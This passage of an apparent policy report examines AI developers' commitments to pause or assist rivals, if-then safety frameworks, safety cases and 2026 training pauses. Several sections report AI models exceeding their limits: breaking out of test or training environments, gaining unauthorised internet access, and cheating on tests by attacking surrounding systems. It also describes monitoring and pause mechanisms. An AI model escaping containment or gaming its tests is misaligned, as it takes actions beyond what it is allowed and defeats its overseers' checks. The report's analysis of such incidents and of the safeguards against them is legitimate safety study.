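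Those figures assume that China does not respond. If China speeds up as much as America does, America's chance of being first goes back to about 70%, and both countries have accepted the higher risk without either gaining an advantage.

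## Would a promise to assist a rival near AGI work?

Instead of racing, a developer that is behind can stop and help the leader if it thinks the leader is careful enough. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Campaigners call this the stop-and-assist commitment. It conflicts with the argument that a careful developer should stay in front, because it assumes that another developer may be careful too.

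### What OpenAI promised

The Charter does not define "value-aligned". OpenAI presumably meant a project that shares its aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity, but two companies can share that aim and still disagree about whether to accept military customers or publish their models' weights. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a company can worry a great deal about safety without knowing how to make its system safe. The Charter also does not name a judge, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor qualified.

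OpenAI's only explanation of "close" was an example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Honest forecasters can differ widely on whether that condition has been met. The trigger may also leave less time than it seems to. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years, and the monthly chance stays constant until it does, the chance is 29% for the first year and 16% for the first six months. A company that waits for the trigger before negotiating may still be negotiating when the leader reaches AGI.

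"Assist" could mean many things. OpenAI might only stand aside, which requires little trust and no transfer of secrets. It might lend safety researchers, who could test the leader's system and shorten the time needed to make it safe. It might hand over computing power, which would extend the leader's advantage over everyone else but could also bring AGI sooner. "Stop competing" is also unclear, because a company could stop training stronger models but keep selling the ones it has.

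OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements". That was reasonable in 2018, when Anthropic did not yet exist and nobody could know who the rivals would be. But nobody has written the terms of the agreement OpenAI promised to reach.

### Why it could make the leader safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a runner-up that withdraws can no longer undercut the leader. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so its system can be only 20% safe. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader only has to stay ahead of the third developer, so its system can be 80% safe. If the runner-up's staff and computers also raise the leader's capability by 0.1, the leader's system can be completely safe.

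The promise also becomes more tempting to break when the leader relies on it. With the leader at 80% safety, the runner-up expects a payoff of 0.4 if it keeps its word. If it breaks its word, it can win with a system that is almost 70% safe, for a payoff of almost 0.7. A leader that foresees this will not slow down. For the promise to work, the runner-up has to give up something it cannot quickly take back, or gain enough from the leader's success that it no longer wants to win. In this example, an agreement to share the gains would have to reduce the runner-up's enmity from 0.5 to about 0.12.

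The time gained also depends on who is left in the race. If OpenAI withdrew, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers would still be in it. Leads are now so short that one company's promise might give the leader a few extra months, which is enough for more tests but not for a long programme of alignment research.

### Choosing whom to help

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that seem most likely to need such an agreement, are roughly level. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that they made the most capable AI systems in September 2026. OpenAI's promise covers a project that comes close "before we do", so, read literally, it does not apply to a tie, but a tie is the most dangerous case in the race model. If both companies had made the promise, each might claim to be the leader and wait for the other to stop.

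A rule for ties would fix this. Companies within, say, three months of each other could agree to form a joint project or to let an outside body choose which one continues. Even choosing one at random might gain time. Suppose each company has an independent 55% chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. If one company stops, that chance falls to 55%, as long as it doesn't lend the other enough computing power to make up the difference.

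Any such rule needs a way to compare the companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI has published its own results over time as a step towards a shared measure. Perplexity alone would not show which company is closest to AGI, because a model can predict text well and still handle long tasks badly. An outside body would also have to measure companies' unreleased models.

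A runner-up may also distrust the leader. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He may be wrong, but a company that would lose billions by standing aside has an incentive to decide that its rival does not deserve help. The solution is to replace the Charter's terms "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" with conditions that an outsider can check. For example, the leader could have to admit embedded evaluators and set aside a stated period for safety work before it relies on a new model. The runner-up could then help in stages. It would stop training stronger models at once, lend safety researchers next, and provide computing power only after the leader had met the conditions for some months.

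OpenAI's directors are poorly placed to judge a competitor. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a web page by critics of the company. Both the leader and the runner-up would trust a panel more if neither could appoint it alone.

A company could also make a false or premature claim about how close it is to AGI. Appearing close attracts investors, and under a working stop-and-assist agreement it would also remove a rival. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* objects that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition. OpenAI left out its results on GDPval, its own test of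 economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Good results would not have proved the claim either, since GDPval consists of single tasks rather than jobs that last for months.

Brockman may have been sincere, but people have used "AGI" to mean very different things. OpenAI's Charter has one definition, and its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly had another, which depended on whether OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profit. An agreement should therefore contain a single definition and require a developer that claims to be close to AGI to prove it by letting outsiders test its newest model on long, real-world tasks. The runner-up's duty to stop competing could lapse after six months unless the testers confirmed the claim.

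A leader might also hide how close it is to AGI, to protect its secrets or avoid attracting thieves. The runner-up would then keep racing in good faith, not knowing that the leader had reached the agreed threshold. Testers bound by confidentiality could tell the runner-up that the threshold had been reached without revealing anything else.

### After the runner-up has stopped

A leader that slows down to work on safety may lose its place to a third developer. In the example above, the third developer had a capability of 0.5, which left the leader plenty of room for safety work. If it had 0.75, the leader could make its system only 30% safe, even after the runner-up had withdrawn. A better promise would cover what the runner-up does if a less careful company catches up, such as giving the leader more computing power or rejoining the race.

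But a runner-up that keeps its staff and chips ready to resume could also resume for selfish reasons. An outside panel could reduce this problem by deciding when the company may resume. More signatories would also help, since each company that agrees to stand aside leaves the leader with one fewer competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but those promises do not commit either company to stop competing.

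The leader could also become too powerful. If the two strongest developers combine their efforts, one group of managers may control a technology that nobody else can match. In the Charter, OpenAI also pledges to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and it could hardly keep that pledge while helping a project likely to concentrate power in this way. Altman now stresses this danger. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring.

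The runner-up has the most influence over the leader before handing anything over, so it should set its terms then. It could require the leader to publish its safety methods, give other people broad access to the finished system, and accept outside directors or government supervision for the most dangerous uses. It could also limit its help to safety research. That would add less to the leader's power, but it would also make it easier for a third developer to catch up.

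### Shareholders and the price of stopping

Shareholders would probably object to this, because they would lose most of what they paid for. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its owners'. Such a company's board normally decides how to weigh these interests, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) explains.

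OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in October 2025, when it restructured and signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not the stockholders' financial interests. So if the board treats a decision to stop competing as a safety issue, it may not refuse because investors would lose money.

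The board could also call the same decision a commercial one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly described what it counts as "safety and security". Investors also have some power over the directors. A two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove directors, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Even the nonprofit, which guards the mission, has a reason to favour growth, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

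OpenAI could reduce these conflicts by writing the promise into its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out its purpose and powers. The certificate could state that standing aside is a safety decision, and OpenAI could tell investors this before it sells shares to the public. To compensate investors in the company that stops, the leader could also give them a share of its future profits. This would reduce their objections and lower enmity, making the company that stops less likely to break its promise.

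Kapelko's proposed fund is part of a wider scheme to make cooperation between rivals profitable. A matchmaker would pair AI companies that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or technical discoveries. Kapelko argues that such deals are rare because companies have to find out what the other can offer, agree on who owns the results, draw up contracts without revealing secrets, and check that both sides comply. A specialist matchmaker could do this more cheaply. It would charge a fee for each deal, spend the money on alignment research, and exclude any company that secretly bypassed it. Kapelko expects the threat of losing future deals to be enough to deter this, since there are only a few leading developers.

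Each deal also makes the race more dangerous, because it makes both projects more valuable and so brings deployment closer. Kapelko sets the fee equal to this added danger:

r = λ·exp(−λτ)·D·2(k − 1)/µ

As in Tan's model, D is the loss from a disaster, τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. Cooperation multiplies the value of the two projects by k, and µ is the yearly rate at which that value grows anyway. The last part of the formula, 2(k − 1)/µ, is roughly how much sooner the companies deploy. The rest of the formula is the expected harm per year of safety research lost.

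The companies will make a deal only if they gain more than the fee. Kapelko assumes that their gain will usually be much larger than the fee, but the formula does not support this when a disaster would do great damage. If each project is worth V, the two companies together gain 2(k − 1)V. The factor k then cancels out, and a deal is worthwhile only if V is greater than λ·exp(−λτ)·D/µ. In the earlier example from Tan's model, the prize is 4, the loss from a disaster is 20 and the chance that the system is safe is 80%. If safety research halves the risk every year, the companies in this example will accept the fee only if the value of their projects more than doubles every year. If the disaster is extinction, the correct fee could exceed the value of any company, in which case nobody would make a deal and the fund would stay empty.

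Where companies do pay, the fund speeds up safety research until they no longer want to rush into an expected loss. In the same example, the fund would have to raise the chance of a safe system from 80% to about 98%. Doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 30% if research starts from a low level, because the money takes time to have an effect. In the stricter version of Kapelko's model, if even a little of the money leaks into capability work, adding deals beyond a certain point does more harm than good.

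Kapelko assumes the gains from cooperation instead of measuring them. The scheme also doesn't require either company to stop, so both keep racing with more resources than before. A matchmaker might be more useful as a broker for a stop-and-assist agreement. It could price the staff and computing power one company lends the other, and check that both keep to the terms.

### Whether OpenAI is legally bound

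In the October 2025 memorandum, OpenAI agreed that its public benefit corporation (PBC) would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". On the wider reading, OpenAI assured California that it would follow these principles, so ignoring them would breach the agreement. On the narrower reading, OpenAI only has to publish the Charter, and the quoted words just describe it.

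The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the memorandum, which lists the changes that need the nonprofit's written approval and those that require 21 days' notice to the Attorney General. Changes to the Charter are on neither list. OpenAI could therefore probably rewrite the promise without warning, though the Attorney General might reply that he relied on the Charter as it stood when he agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

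Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had recommitted itself to the promise, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had required the new company to adopt the Charter. It quoted a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". OpenAI's original restructuring plan, published in December 2024, had not mentioned the Charter. But Not For Private Gain also acknowledged that the promise was not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. With that caveat, the claim is about right. The memorandum gives the promise some official standing, but probably does not make it enforceable.

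The agreement as a whole is binding. The Superior Court in San Francisco can settle disputes about it, and neither side can end it alone. But it applies only to OpenAI and the Attorney General, so a rival has no obvious right to demand help under it. Even a judge who accepted the wider reading would struggle to order OpenAI to assist a rival on terms the parties never agreed on.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the way it had tested dangerous models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He relied on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company that publishes a promise it does not intend to keep might also mislead the public, but it is unclear whether a court would apply such a law to the Charter.

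### A newer set of principles

*Our principles*, which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, does not include the promise. In it, Altman wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker in some respects, because it includes no trigger and would not require OpenAI to stop competing. But it is also broader, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead or when several companies are level, cases the Charter's promise does not cover.

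OpenAI left its promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival out of its new principles, but did not withdraw it. Its Charter page still contained the promise on 24 June, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. Desmarais reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which was a natural conclusion from the new principles alone.

OpenAI's other statements suggest that the April text now guides its work. In a public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles in Altman's text shape how it builds AI, yet the memorandum gives that role to the Charter. Altman had promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles changed, but by September the company had said little publicly about how it regarded the old promise. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission, which the memorandum requires,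 whether it was still committed to the promise and to describe any preparations. OpenAI had not yet published that report.

In its 2023 statement on AGI, OpenAI listed the promise together with a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit that could override commercial interests, as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome. Its later restructuring removed the cap and narrowed the nonprofit's control. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they agree on common safety standards. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. A company could refuse to build an unsafe system without offering to help a safer rival, so this stated preference does not replace the promise to assist.

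### Whether a rival is close enough now

The case that OpenAI should already be helping a competitor rests on OpenAI's own forecasts. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, a competitor at about the same level probably has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. FeedBagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an article's argument that Anthropic's methods and culture make it the kind of project the Charter describes, so OpenAI should give way.

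One good reply is that Anthropic may be no closer to AGI than OpenAI is, and the promise applies only to a project that gets close first. Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI could reasonably question whether Anthropic is careful enough. And if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get close first, and the promise no longer has any effect. But his claim relies on a generous reading of the Charter's definition of AGI, and he presented it as a personal view.

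The OpenAI chief executive's estimate therefore probably meets the two-year condition in OpenAI's example, but there is no clear evidence that a qualifying rival is ahead, so OpenAI is not plainly breaking its promise by continuing to compete. Anthropic would have to pull clearly ahead before the promise applied, and even then OpenAI would decide whether Anthropic was safe enough to help.

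## Which conditions can a developer set in advance for stopping?

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival depends on how close another company is to AGI. A developer can also make a promise that depends on what its own models can do. In an if-then commitment, a company states that if a model reaches a certain capability, specific safeguards must be in place before work continues. The company decides this before it has a finished model to sell or a rival about to overtake it.

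### From a named danger to a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI names three capabilities that could plausibly lead to severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it, and only if the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

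It then sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model has reached it. If the results are unclear, experts investigate further. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a criminal might find a way around refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because better tools may later enable the same model to do more.

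A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls before it had a firm answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious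 alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, but smaller training runs continued.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra was Critical. The model had a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

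In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it, Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never tried it. OpenAI released Astra two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

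OpenAI therefore slowed down before it was certain, as the framework advises for models that seem likely to become Critical. But it never halted all of Astra's development. It restarted its largest RL run on 28 August and announced the Critical finding four days later, when it already considered the safeguards sufficient, so the requirement to halt had no effect. A company that chooses when to make the finding can often avoid a halt this way, though in this case at least some safeguards were in place first.

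OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the September announcement, OpenAI used the two conditions from the 2025 version and mentioned no new ones. Outsiders could read about the safeguards but had no detailed Critical standard to check them against.

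Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who made the decision on Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

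### How Anthropic's pledge to pause became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

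Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

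Yet Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose, because it expected the pledge to become harmful.

In the current version, 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, defined as models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risk well, it will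 delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the greatest pressure to cut precautions in this situation, which may well be the normal one, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and its postponed training run in November shows that it may delay without being obliged to. But the April statement does not specify what would make the company stop in those cases.

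The threshold may also be close. Anthropic will count progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly a major cause, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. METR was not applying Anthropic's definition, but its estimate is close enough to the threshold that the choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic has crossed it.

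A speed-up that nearly meets Anthropic's threshold would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months in a row, it helps OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to say openly that it would not keep its old promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In a second article on the policy, he calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

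The loss of trust matters in a race because, in the example based on Tan's model, even modest trust kept a firm from rushing. A pledge that lapses when a rival gets close gives that rival little reason to expect restraint. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is better for building trust because it rewards them for being careful. But the promise requires strong evidence about all competitors, so a single secretive laboratory could release Anthropic from it.

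### When a rival is less careful

Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a model would already have raised the danger to the world, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. For example, refusing to help criminals does less good if they can get the same help elsewhere.

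OpenAI may do this only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The last two conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but they only slow it. If every developer keeps its safeguards just slightly more protective than those of the worst developer, they can all end up close to that level, much as in Polborn's model.

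OpenAI's provision is still stricter than Anthropic's rule when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI needs proof of a rival's carelessness before it can relax its requirements, so they stay in force if the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Because developers hide their newest models, this difference could determine whether they stop.

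Rivals can also influence OpenAI in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI does not require a public announcement of that judgement.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and called it exploratory. The company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and sets alert thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. In 2025 the company extended its reviews to large internal deployments of models that might greatly speed up AI research. It also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an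 early comparison, found that the three companies it compared had all set conditions for halting development and deployment. Anthropic has since weakened its conditions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or with weaker precautions than its rivals', if all of them are careful | A Critical model without sufficient safeguards; for release, a High model without them | A dangerous capability without sufficient safeguards |
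| Training and internal use | Both, in those two situations | Both at the Critical level; some limits on internal use at High | Development, and some large internal deployments |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with extra approval in some cases | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Yes, if a careless rival is close | Yes, if OpenAI confirms that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Yes, if others do not adopt similar protocols |

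When Anthropic accepts a high risk partly because other companies' models already create one, the report that justifies going ahead needs extra approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This check is useful because the people who run the company day to day are more likely to find the comparison with rivals convincing.

### Making the developer show that a model is safe

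Under an ordinary if-then commitment, work continues until a test shows danger, so a test that misses the danger lets a dangerous model through. Better governance would not remove this weakness. For example, if one in five models at some stage is dangerous, and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one, a model that passes still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous. To bring that chance below 1%, the test would have to catch about 96% of the dangerous models.

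A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed test environment may not be safe with internet access. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions about both development and deployment, including internal deployment.

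To make a safety case, a developer states a claim, such as "this model will not break out of its training environment", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that the model lacks the skill to break out, that it would not try to, or that containment and monitoring would stop it. Each argument needs different evidence. For example, a low score on hacking tests supports the claim about skill only if the tests measured the model's full ability. If the developer can support none of these arguments well enough, it has to wait, even if no test has found a problem.

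The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it lacks dangerous skills, but this stops working as models improve. A developer could once show that a model was harmless because it was bad at hacking, but that isn't true of Astra. Anthropic expects safety arguments to rely less on what models can't do and more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence of how models tend to behave. It also warns that once AI systems can automate research, they may produce much of this evidence themselves, so reviewers will have to consider whether a model has manipulated it.

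After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI moved towards this approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI developers could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants to review and pause training runs. After staff write the safety case, someone from another team looks for holes in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert within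 a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI would also pause all affected runs if it found a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have handled Astra differently. It would have had to write down why each RL run was safe before continuing it, instead of deciding for itself when the evidence of danger was strong enough. The single veto is also stronger than the 2025 framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only RL training. They would not stop the company from using a finished model internally. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for internal and external deployment too.

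The value of a safety case also depends on who judges it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its main claim, which shows that a developer can write a long argument, believe it, and still leave important gaps. Without an outside reviewer who can reject the safety case, the people writing it may in practice only have to convince their colleagues, who also want the next model.

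### Who can change the rule

A larger problem with all of these commitments is that the company writes the rule, decides whether a model has met the conditions, and can amend the rule at any time. A promise to stop requires almost no sacrifice early on, but a large one once the company has a valuable model and a close rival. Managers then have the strongest reason to find that the model is just below the threshold or that the threshold was set in the wrong place.

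An amendment can be reasonable and still look suspicious. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to misuse one by getting around its safeguards. That is plausible, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if the stricter standard had been easy to meet.

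Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and employees can report breaches anonymously. The company also plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic may publish a policy change on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

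Amodei's own promise is even harder to check. He wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he named no test or threshold that would convince him of this. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognize that situation, or stop if it did.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), who helped popularise if-then commitments, recommends that companies treat these commitments like software, publishing an early version and improving it as they find faults. He points out that nuclear regulators can put numbers on a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators can demand trials with defined measures of health. Nobody can yet do the same for AI, because the most dangerous systems have not been built and the possible harms are very broad. Developing mature methods could take decades.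 He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their rules, and whether they answer the questions they left open, than attack the rules for lacking rigour.

This is a good defence of vague first drafts. The alternative in 2023 was probably no commitments at all. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that company frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Frequent revision can also improve rules. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six because its staff were spending their time repeating tests instead of improving them.

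But an AI company, unlike a software company fixing a faulty product, may revise a safety rule because the rule is working as intended. Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because of what competitors might do, and more experience with testing would not have removed that reason. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued for the change and now considers the earlier specific commitments a mistake, according to Mowshowitz.

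Companies could tighten a rule immediately but announce any loosening 90 days ahead, so that staff, evaluators and rivals could object. This would let them revise their rules but make it harder to escape one under pressure. A company with a three-month lead might lose it during those 90 days, so it would be strongly tempted to drop the notice period too, unless doing so required the agreement of somebody outside the company.

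## What happened when developers delayed training or release?

Written conditions have had little to do with the delays that developers have actually made. Managers decided on most of them case by case, and several of the 2026 pauses came after AI agents had got out of test or training environments and into computer systems they had no permission to use. These are the best-documented cases:

| Date | Developer | What stopped | What went on | Stated reason | Length and end | Could outsiders check it? |
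|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-4 | Work on assistants, and the launch of ChatGPT | Safety testing | About six months, then release | Partly: outside experts tested the model |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Use by selected partners from April; releases of weaker Claude models | Danger of cyberattacks | Four months, then release with extra safeguards | Partly: partners used the model, but only Anthropic vouches for the February date |
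| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | RL on models due for release, and the largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | No |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and some cybersecurity tests | Other training, product releases | Failures during tests | Several weeks | No |
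| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents; customer products | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, then resumption after repairs | Partly: one of the flaws it found is on public record |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | The model's failure to keep within its limits in tests | Planned release called off | No |
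| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, product releases | Protection of weights, and alignment | At least six weeks; unfinished in early December | Partly: its share prospectus mentions the delay |

### Finished models that the public could not use

Besides testing GPT-4 for six months, OpenAI needed approval from a safety board it had set up with Microsoft, its main investor, before releasing the model. OpenAI said in 2023 that this board decides whether either company may deploy a model above a certain capability, but not whether to train one. The board could therefore have delayed GPT-4's release, but not the work on its successor.

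Anthropic held back Mythos because the model could help criminals find flaws in software. When it announced Mythos in April 2026, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) contrasts this known danger with the case of GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019 because it did not know what the model might do. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar tool.

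Amodei said in October that Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February but spent four extra months building safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. He also worried that other developers could train their models on Mythos's answers and copy its dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

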